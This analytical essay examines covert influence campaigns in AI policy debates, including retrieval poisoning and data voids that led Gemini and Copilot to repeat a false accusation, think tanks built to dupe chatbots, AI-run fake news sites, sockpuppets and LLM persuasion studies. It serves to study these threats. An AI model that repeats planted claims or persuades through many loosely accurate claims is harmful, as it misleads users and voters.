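On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. More than 850,000 people viewed the video on its first day. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. It is not clear whether the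 group targeted the assistants or benefited from them unintentionally.

The assistants were answering questions about what researchers call a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists. Breaking news creates data voids that last a few hours or days, but a small institution may be one permanently. If only a few web pages discuss a five-person biosecurity group, a single hostile report could supply much of what an assistant finds about it.

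The Hanover Institute for Public Policy seems to have targeted AI assistants deliberately. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) found that the institute published at least 100 unsigned reports on Israel and Palestine in just over a week in August 2026. Many of the reports had a title that was a question someone might ask a chatbot, and answered it in a neutral tone with footnotes. A small notice at the bottom of the site disclosed that a company called Piro had created the institute for the Israeli government's advertising agency.

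The notice makes Hanover less covert than the Burke Institute. A careful visitor could learn who was behind it, but someone who reads only an AI assistant's summary probably could not. Responsible Statecraft inferred the aim from the form of the reports and from Piro's website, which advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". This is good evidence of intent, but it does not show whether any assistant relied on the reports.

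Planting text does not always work. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, audited Claude seven times after it gained web search in March 2025. Across those audits, Claude cited the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in support of a falsehood only twice. The audits cover one assistant and one network, so they do not show how Gemini or Copilot would behave.

### What persuasion experiments measure

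Experiments can show whether a message changes the minds of people who have read it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the early research, describes studies in which short AI-written arguments shifted people's views on issues such as carbon taxes and an assault weapons ban. In later studies, people could argue with the model.

The largest of these is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and then discussed it, typically for about nine minutes, with a model set up to persuade them. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group.

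| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Average persuasive conversation | About 9 points |
| Most persuasive combination of methods | About 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at first |
| Conversation compared with a 200-word message | 41 percent more persuasive with GPT-4o, 52 percent with GPT-4.5 |
| Training a model specifically to persuade | Up to 51 percent more persuasive |
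| Changing the instructions given to the model | Up to 27 percent more persuasive |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | Less than 1 point on average |
| Effect of GPT-4o conversations after a month | 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained |

These are large effects for political persuasion. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would be unlikely to deter a propagandist. The weak effect of tailoring is evidence against the concern, raised in trevor's 2023 posts, that manipulation depends on detailed data about each target. An attacker may do nearly as well by sending everyone the same series of plausible claims.

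Other experiments have had similar results. In *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand of Cornell University discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with ordinary campaign advertisements and concluded that AI could be "a powerful alternative for persuasion".

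These numbers don't apply to social media, where most people scroll past an argument in their feed. Researchers pay their participants, so nearly all of them read the argument and answer it.

Suppose a written message moves an attentive reader by 7 points and appears in the feeds of 100,000 people. If 1 percent of them read it as carefully as a paid study participant would, and the rest are unmoved, the average change across the whole audience is 0.01 × 7, or 0.07 points. Making the message twice as persuasive would raise that to only 0.14 points. Getting 5 percent of people to read it carefully would raise it to 0.35, but a better argument does little to attract their attention.

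People outside an experiment also hear counterarguments, and some of the effect fades within weeks. The experiments are closer to real situations in which people choose to talk to an AI assistant or a false persona draws them into a long exchange. Swarms and planted text are therefore more worrying than bulk posting. But a stranger who starts a political argument online may be ignored or blocked, and the experiments don't measure how often that happens.

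### Legislators' staff and other small audiences

A campaign can also affect policy without persuading the public. Patrick Warren, Linvill and their colleagues at Clemson studied 11 false stories from Storm-1516 about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One was that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could follow the story by counting posts on X that contained both words.

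In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill says that in the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy. The count shows how much people discussed a story rather than whether they believed it, since posts that mock or rebut the story also use its keywords. Linvill argues that propaganda can work through discussion alone, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

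Legislators' staff may be easier to influence than the public. There are few of them, so an operator can write to each one and answer every reply. Their job includes reading messages and reports from strangers, so an operator would have little trouble getting their attention. Many also cover a dozen subjects. An aide with an hour to learn about laboratory safety may not notice that the institute behind a polished briefing has no history. If the aide checks the briefing's claims with an AI assistant, the assistant may confirm them because it draws on the same briefing. If a vote depends on a few undecided members, misleading five aides could matter more than shifting national opinion by a fraction of a point.

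However, specialists know their field and one another. Alex Engler discovered that the invitation from "Lynne Parker" was fake by asking colleagues. A staffer can call a real expert, and lobbyists on the other side have an incentive to point out a fake. The easiest targets are probably people with influence over a subject they do not know well.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Researchers at Vanderbilt University who examined the documents said GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. These profiles could help someone tailor messages to politicians, but they are not evidence that anyone sent any such messages.

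The closest thing to a direct test is a field experiment that the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner published in 2023. They sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. Most offices evidently could not tell the difference, or did not try, and current models write far better than GPT-3.

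But a reply to a letter does not show that the letter changed a vote. The experiment did not test whether the letters changed what legislators or their staff believed about public opinion, or whether a briefing from an invented institute would have done so. There seems to be no published experiment on the second question, perhaps partly because researchers would have to deceive people while they were making law.

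## Which covert campaigns have targeted the debate over AI safety?

Invented journalists have also approached groups that work on AI policy. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus. Chen asked him to comment for an article about a Tennessee AI bill. The article already had a title and a slant, and Chen offered only a written interview.

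Calvin sent a screenshot of the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent and that Acutus had no human reporters. Johnston is a critic of the companies he writes about, and he says an anonymous account tied to the same political network had already attacked him, so he is not a neutral investigator. However, other people could check most of his evidence about the site, because it came from code and records that Acutus left open to any visitor.

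### How Acutus made its articles

Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races and pharmacy reform. It called its work "expert-sourced journalism" but named no editors or writers. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram rated 69 percent of the articles as fully AI-written, 28 percent as partly AI-written and only three articles as human work. Such programs make mistakes, but Pangram would have had to misjudge a great many articles to produce this result by error alone.

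The site's code is better evidence, because it included the private page for creating articles. An operator entered a topic, background "for the AI to use" and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", then pressed a button to generate a draft. An automated review scored the draft and listed problems for someone to resolve.

Acutus also exposed its records of these reviews. In the median article, 44 seconds passed between the first resolved problem and the last, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later, which is too little time for anyone to check the facts of a full-length article. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway.

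Many quotations seem to have come from material already on the web, but at least one expert took part willingly. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been "pleased to share my thoughts" with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. His quotes appeared in an article about hiring people for their skills, published eight days before a bill on that subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives.

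Acutus also wrote about John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who campaigns on the risks of AI. Sherman had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood those risks. The article named the clients of his separate video business and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. It said that none agreed to comment, though one had supposedly "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. If Acutus did send those messages, they could have cost Sherman work even if nobody read the article.

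One commenter on Johnston's investigation complained that Acutus had also smeared PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and had ignored requests for corrections. Another called the scheme "largely inconsequential", arguing that anyone could have protected themselves by looking up the supposed reporter.

The site had very few readers. Google searches turned up almost nothing about it, and Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. But Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers and gave AI companies' software broad permission to collect them. Its operators may have hoped to reach people through AI assistants, as the Hanover Institute apparently did, although there is no sign that any assistant repeated Acutus's claims.

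### Who paid for Acutus?

The code shows the method but not the client. Johnston inferred the client from a chain of business relationships, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

Johnston started with Patrick Hynes, who had written or reposted two of the four posts that linked to Acutus. Hynes is president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Acutus had quoted him as an expert, and its articles often favoured the interests of his firm's clients. Johnston inferred from this that Novus was running the site. This is a reasonable guess, but a publicist may also share an obscure article because it helps a client.

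Novus publicly lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. The super PAC had $125 million, mainly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15 percent of Acutus's articles dealt with AI, and those articles tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments.

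None of this proves that money for the articles travelled along the chain, since a public relations firm can have a client that knows nothing of its work for others. The strongest evidence came from Leading the Future itself, in a reply quoted by Obsolete, a publication highly critical of OpenAI. The super PAC said it had first heard of Acutus from Johnston's article. It blamed "a third-party vendor" for using the site without telling it, and said it had stopped working with the vendor. Leading the Future therefore accepts that one of its contractors probably used the site, but it is unknown whether anyone at the super PAC asked for the articles or for the email to Encode.

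OpenAI has denied any part in the super PAC Leading the Future, but its published denials do not mention Acutus. A spokesperson told WIRED in May that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future or its sister organisation, Build American AI. In June, OpenAI said that Brockman and his wife had supported the super PAC in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct it or have any visibility into its operations.

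Obsolete gives reasons to doubt how separate OpenAI is from Leading the Future and Build American AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped to set up Leading the Future, though he says he is no longer involved in running it. Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI again denied. Johnston calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but the public record supports only the narrower claim that OpenAI's president paid for much of it and an OpenAI executive helped to create it. Johnston's article contains no reply from Novus.

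### Two anonymous accounts

Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", spoke as one of them and used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with Leading the Future have blamed inflammatory language of this kind for attacks on Altman.

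If one organisation was behind both accounts, it was inflaming the dispute from both sides. In 2023, trevor warned that outsiders might do this. An account that pretends to support the movement can do it more harm than one that attacks it openly, because readers will hold the whole movement responsible for the account's threats. John Doomer may also have begun as a parody. It boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems, though someone who saw only the rifle could easily have taken the account seriously.

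The allegation is circumstantial. A link between an account and an organisation does not show who wrote the posts or whether anyone in charge approved them. Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He says the account that attacked him posted AI-generated messages to make opposition to OpenAI's critics look like a grassroots movement.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and has lobbied against American limits on selling them to China. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence believed Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of accounts on X quickly defended him, six of them in nearly the same words. Johnston's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced them to a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets. The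 article appeared in Model Republic, The Midas Project's own publication.

The accounts had begun advocating for Nvidia a year earlier and had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They argued against export controls, played down chip smuggling and attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Their main target was Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official who campaigns for tighter controls. They also targeted researchers at two other think tanks and members of Congress from both parties, and one account replied "Peabrains" to a post by the House committee on China.

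Dozens of the accounts replied to McGuire more than 100 times in about a year, or roughly twice a week. A public figure can probably tolerate that, and insults such as "You're incredibly loud but no substance!" are unlikely to change anyone's view of chip exports. The accounts could do more harm by misleading onlookers, since they posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil artist. A congressional staffer who read the replies might conclude that ordinary Americans were angry about export controls, though nobody has measured whether this happened.

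It is unclear whether AI wrote the posts. The near-identical defences of Huang look more like copying from a script, as do one account's three posts in eight minutes calling a congresswoman's post a lie. A language model could easily have varied the wording, but people can use a model carelessly, so the repetition does not rule out AI.

Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Some of the accounts had earlier appeared in an Israeli newspaper's investigation of Koios, a public relations firm, according to *Jensen's affair with a woman suspected of spying for China* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that summarises press coverage. Mark cautions that this does not show Israel organised the campaign, and notes that Reuters has not verified the spying allegation against the woman.

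The same network supported the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. Accounts that promote both a chip company and a militia probably belong to someone who works for hire. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. Nvidia, its investors and its Chinese customers all stood to gain from the accounts' message, so the message alone is not enough to identify the client.

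### Payments to human influencers

Sponsors can also pay influencers to reach their existing audiences. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles about AI. He found at least two dozen such campaigns over more than a year, and most of the posts disclosed no payment. The influencers had 14 million followers between them, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, though many of those followers will not have seen the posts.

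Dowdell found the campaigns through their links. Each link briefly sent the reader through a tracking address containing a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links ended at a page address that named Urban Legend, a marketing company, as the source of the visit. An archived copy of the company's software contained an agreement to pay creators for clicks and other actions. This evidence ties the campaigns to Urban Legend fairly firmly, but it does not prove that a particular influencer was paid for a particular post, and it usually does not identify the client. Urban Legend declined to comment.

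The campaigns did not serve a single company. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", while others defended the Trump administration's chip policy, including Nvidia's sales to China. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Some of the campaigns targeted OpenAI, even though its president had helped to fund a group connected to one of them.

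The evidence about payment is more direct in a case from May 2026, because the people recruiting influencers offered a reporter, Lorenz, money to warn her followers about Chinese AI. She wrote about the campaign for WIRED. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video carrying Build American AI's message.

AI seems to have had only a minor part in these campaigns. A model could write the script for an influencer's video for a few cents, but the sponsor pays $5,000 to reach followers who trust her, and AI cannot easily supply those. Several of the promoted editorials did appear on Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, and a detector rated the site's other editorials as largely AI-written.

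The evidence for some suspected campaigns is much weaker. In January 2026, conservative influencers criticized the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill that would require a review of advanced AI chip exports similar to the one for arms sales. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the surge of posts began the day after Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared the posts to earlier promotional campaigns for films. The influencers may have been paid, but influencers also copy one another and respond to the same news.

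### Chinese accounts against American data centres

Other covert campaigns have pushed towards restraint on AI. In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It called the campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. They asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and comic strips saying that data centres were driving up families' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X. The operators based some of the comic strips on a regional newspaper's genuine reporting on electricity prices, and the accounts also posted links to real news stories.

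They also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins to several platforms and to polish reports on how to keep fake accounts active. Besides their work on AI, they tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them.

The Tech and Tariffs group asked for comments and cartoons that attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons show Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this group to a set of accounts on X that falsely claimed a breach of ChatGPT users' data. The evidence for the link is that the accounts reposted one another and that accounts from both sets quoted the same post within a few hours. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the false claims.

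OpenAI could read the operators' requests, so there is little doubt that they used AI. It could not tell why Chinese propagandists had chosen an American model to complain about American AI. OpenAI has a stake in the matter, since it needs data centres and the false claims were about it. But it found that most of the posts got little or no response, which does not help it blame China for public opposition. It placed the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, with "no evidence of meaningful breakout".

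### X's announcement and the "psyop" accusation

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Those 200 claimed that data centres raised household electricity prices and strained the grid, and some posted AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners growing rich at the public's expense, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

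Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who studied the false stories about Zelenskyy, searched for the accounts and found at least 59. They had published 90 posts over a few days in January and received no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

X probably found some of the same accounts that OpenAI described in June. TechSpot reported that at least two of X's example images also appeared in OpenAI's report, and DiResta thinks the networks partly overlap (*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). The two announcements are therefore weak evidence that there were two separate campaigns.

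DiResta also complains that X left out the most useful information. It did not say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing or how many people had seen any of the posts. The company, then called Twitter, used to give such data to outside researchers. One release in 2022 covered six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which got no likes. "Evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," DiResta writes. She considers both X and OpenAI interested parties. X's owner, Elon Musk, has an AI business that depends on data centres.

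Politicians and investors took the announcement to explain the opposition to data centres. *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, published in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that has often made the same case, quotes their reactions. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, said that China and other adversaries were running "psyop" campaigns to divide Americans and that "it has been working". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, said that negative feeling about data centres had "started with China".

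Polls suggest that opposition to data centres has another cause. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in early August, up from 49 percent in February and March. The increase came after the posts that Linvill found, but those posts had drawn no response. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work for Twitter, said a Chinese plot was an unlikely explanation because the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York agreed on the subject.

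The accounts had reached almost nobody until X's announcement put their cartoons in the national news. The announcement also gave supporters of data centres an argument against genuine opponents. The publisher of the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site, had no connection with the accounts but had to explain this after X showed them sharing one of his articles.

AI safety groups could easily find themselves in the same position. Many of them want governments to slow or restrict the development of advanced AI. When a Chinese operation promotes the same goal, their opponents can dismiss the demand as Chinese propaganda without answering it. So far, most of the people accused have been worried about electricity and water rather than losing control of AI. But Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a research group, has already blamed a "NIMBY/anti-AI coalition" that includes both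 groups. In June, a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged foreign propaganda against American AI.

### Hidden support for caution

Advocates of caution could use the same methods, and there are a few signs that someone has. Three of the articles that Dowdell traced to Urban Legend took a cautionary or pro-safety view of AI. If a sponsor paid influencers to share them without disclosing the payment, those posts misled readers in the same way as the ones promoting Nvidia. The sponsor could be a safety group or a company that wants stricter rules for its rivals.

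The Free Beacon has made broader allegations, reporting that foreign donors finance opposition to data centres and accusing an American businessman based in China of running a "shadowy influence campaign" against American AI. Foreign funding is a legitimate subject for scrutiny, but it does not by itself make a group's campaign covert.

Suspicion can also fall on people who are plainly sincere. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Obsolete, his message drew more than 100 million views on X in a day and set off conspiracy theories. Obsolete argued that no astroturfing campaign could have reached so many people. The claim about reach is plausible, since most fake accounts attract small audiences. Coxon had also signed the message with his own name.

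The known cases are a poor guide to how often each side runs covert campaigns. The Midas Project looks mainly for misconduct by the AI industry, and OpenAI and X have a commercial interest in exposing foreign opposition to data centres. A covert campaign for AI safety would have attracted less attention from them. One reader of the Acutus investigation also questioned the Midas Project's own openness, pointing out that Model Republic's "About" page did not name an author and asking where its money came from.

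## How much could these attacks raise the risk of a catastrophe?

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much attacks on risk-reduction institutions raise the chance of a catastrophe. Existing surveys and forecasts each cover one part of the question, such as how often hackers attack charities or how likely a man-made epidemic is. A simple model can show how these parts combine.

### A simple model

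An attack adds risk if it makes an institution less effective at preventing a catastrophe:

added risk = P × L × R

P is the chance of a serious attack, L is the share of the institution's effectiveness that the attack would destroy, and R is how far the institution would otherwise have reduced the risk, in percentage points. P and R have to cover the same period. All the numbers in these two examples are invented:

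| | One institution | A whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attack (P) | 20% | 5%, for a coordinated attack |
| Effectiveness lost (L) | 10% | 30% |
| Risk reduction without an attack (R) | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Added risk | 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000 | 0.075 points, or about 1 in 1,300 |

The coordinated attack is a quarter as likely but adds almost 40 times as much risk, mainly because so much more is at stake.

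The comparison is slightly unfair, because 50 institutions like the one in the first column would also reduce risk by 5 points. If each were attacked separately, the total added risk would be 50 × 0.002, or 0.1 points, which is more than the coordinated attack adds. But that total assumes nobody makes up the lost work, and when one research group loses a month, others can often carry on with the same problem. If they made up three-quarters of the loss, the separate attacks would add only 0.025 points. A coordinated attack makes this harder because it also disrupts the groups that might have helped.

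Losing a second safeguard can add much more risk than losing the first. Suppose two evaluators test every new AI model, and each independently catches a dangerous one 90 percent of the time, so both miss it 1 percent of the time. If an attack disables one evaluator, the chance of missing the model rises to 10 percent. If it disables both, nobody catches the model, so the second loss adds ten times as much risk as the first.

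One attack can harm many institutions if they share software or a funder. The Center for AI Safety describes a wave of attacks on software shared across the AI industry, in which hackers stole private information potentially worth billions of dollars and installed backdoors on developers' computers. AI safety groups use much of the same software. A leak from a shared funder could also embarrass dozens of its grantees at once.

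Similarly, an attacker can do more damage than a random accident by choosing when to strike. An office that has to close for a month loses about 8 percent of a year's work if the work is spread evenly. If half the year's value depends on a conference held that month and the rest is spread evenly, it loses about 54 percent. An accident at a random time causes an average loss of about 8 percent in both cases, but an attacker who can choose the month can cause the 54 percent loss every time.

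The model leaves out two kinds of harm. Stolen information can be dangerous even if the institution keeps working perfectly. An attack can also make an institution harmful, which can push L above 100 percent. For example, an evaluator might declare a dangerous AI model safe because someone altered the test results.

### What is known about each number

The best data on P come from ordinary charities. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, found that 28 percent of charities noticed a breach or attack within a year. Of those, 11 percent suffered any negative outcome, which is about 3 percent of all charities. The median cost of a charity's most disruptive incident was £0, and 95 percent of these incidents cost no more than £1,000.

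Serious attacks on ordinary charities therefore seem to be rare, although the survey misses breaches that nobody noticed, and DSIT warns that it cannot measure extreme cases well. But a charity that advises governments on AI or biological weapons also attracts spies who would ignore most charities. Reuters reported that the known phishing campaign against AI policy experts targeted fewer than ten people, but nobody can calculate a yearly rate from this without knowing how many campaigns went unnoticed.

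The best measurement of L comes from Pakistan. In July 2011, the public learned that the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban then accused health workers of being spies and claimed that polio vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims. *In vaccines we trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann) compared children born shortly before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist groups. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with high support, relative to those with low support. Health workers had been about as active in both, so rates fell mainly because parents no longer wanted the vaccines.

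The 30 percent in the second example is therefore possible, at least where an audience already trusts the attacker. But rates in low-support districts stayed stable, so the national loss was smaller. The propaganda was also based on something the CIA had really done, so the case is a poor guide to the effect of an invented story. By contrast, the altered vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency barely affected Dutch opinion.

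R is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe the catastrophes that an institution prevented. Forecasts give some idea of how much a set of safeguards might reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, it was 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

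In that scenario, the safeguards lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If a coordinated attack had a 5 percent chance of happening in a year and destroyed 30 percent of their effect, it would add about 0.013 points to the risk on average. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates, for a different scenario, that a rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 percent, also 0.85 points, would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. At that rate, the possibility of an attack would cause about 180 additional deaths a year on average, although in most years nobody would die. The figure would be lower if companies and governments would have adopted most of the safeguards without pressure from outside institutions.

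These forecasts are shaky. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise in which generalist forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates for 2028.

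Funders have not published their own estimate of how much these attacks could raise the risk of a catastrophe. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser gave figures for how many security specialists the field would need, but not for how much risk those specialists would remove.

### The case for concern

Some important work depends on very few people. The treaty against biological weapons has 189 member states, but its support unit has four staff, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Private funding is also concentrated. AI safety papers at three leading conferences since 2019 credited Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next most-credited philanthropic funder ten times.

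Decisions about the treaty are also concentrated in a few meetings. From 2023 to 2026, its members planned to meet for three days a year, with another 15 days for a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group can adopt its final report only by consensus, and a conference due no later than 2027 will consider the results. An attacker might be able to block stronger rules with a forged document that gave one hesitant government an excuse to object, and the members might not return to the question for years.

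Trust may be slow to rebuild, although the evidence for this is mixed. In Pakistan, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann linked higher support for Islamist groups to more polio cases, and a child who misses a vaccine stays unprotected until someone persuades the parents to accept it. The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in 2025 expected attacks on trust to become more important, because they thought AI would help defenders find and fix software flaws, which would push attackers towards impersonation and other deception.

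Theft could also cause harm directly. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone steals a biosecurity group's notes on gaps in a country's defences, and that the theft would raise the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 points. This would add an expected 0.001 points, half as much as in the first example above, even if the group's own work were unaffected. Stolen AI models could be more dangerous, because a thief could remove their safeguards. But AI companies hold nearly all of the most capable models, and the federation's experts compared security at many of these companies to security at universities or start-ups. Evaluators usually test a model without holding a copy, so a break-in at an evaluator would more often expose test results and methods than the model itself.

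### The case for doubt

Most of the covert campaigns that investigators have exposed, including those about AI safety, reached few people. This is some evidence that L is usually close to zero, although the clumsiest campaigns may be the easiest to expose.

Even famous scandals can fade quickly. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith's study of internet searches. After the theft of the East Anglia climate emails, searches for "climategate" halved every six days, falling to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Searches for "global warming hoax" were higher in the year before the leak than in the year after it. Anderegg concluded that scientists were wrong to believe the affair had permanently damaged public trust.

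Searches measure curiosity better than trust, so they do not rule out the loss of trust that Leiserowitz and colleagues found, mainly among conservatives and individualists. Public interest in a scandal fades quickly, which gives an attacker a reason to publish just before a decision. At the rate Anderegg and Goldsmith measured, only about 3 percent of the interest would remain after a month.

The AI safety field has also become harder to disable. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023 and that a record 24 organisations were founded in 2024. Of 954 AI safety papers at two leading conferences in 2026, only about 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, so most published research would continue even if an attack closed all those organisations. Work that depends on confidential access to new models or to officials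 would be much harder to replace.

An attack can also backfire. After Johnston exposed Acutus, Leading the Future had to explain itself, and the groups the site had targeted gained sympathetic coverage. Attackers have to weigh that risk, which protects institutions willing to speak publicly.

Fear of attack can also do harm by leading institutions to take excessive precautions. In the first example, the institution expects to lose 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent, of its effect. Precautions that reduced its effect by more than 2 percent would do more harm than good, even if they prevented every attack. For a team of ten people who each work 220 days a year, 2 percent is 44 working days a year across the team. Precautions can also reduce cooperation. If a biosecurity group stops sharing drafts with foreign colleagues, it loses their corrections every year, even if nobody ever tries to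 spy on it.

For most institutions, attacks are probably a smaller threat than a lack of money or political support, though a well-timed smear could help to cause either. An intruder would struggle to cause as much disruption as ordinary politics has at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI for the US government. The centre has a budget of about $15 million, but the think tank IFP estimates that it would need $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. In June 2026 a Republican senator, Budd (2026), wrote to two senior officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. In August a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), complained that it had no permanent leader, having lost Collin Burns after four days.

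### Could cyberattacks be catastrophic in themselves?

Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a forecasting research group, doubts that human hackers using AI will cause an existential disaster. He could easily imagine annual damage reaching $10 billion to $100 billion within a few years, but is sceptical that it would exceed $1 trillion. He expects technology companies with trillions of dollars at stake to pay for better defences. A defender with a larger budget could use AI to find most of the flaws an attacker would find. States have also mostly avoided the most destructive attacks outside wartime. Gooen says he is not a specialist, and he treats a few narrower dangers separately, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control.

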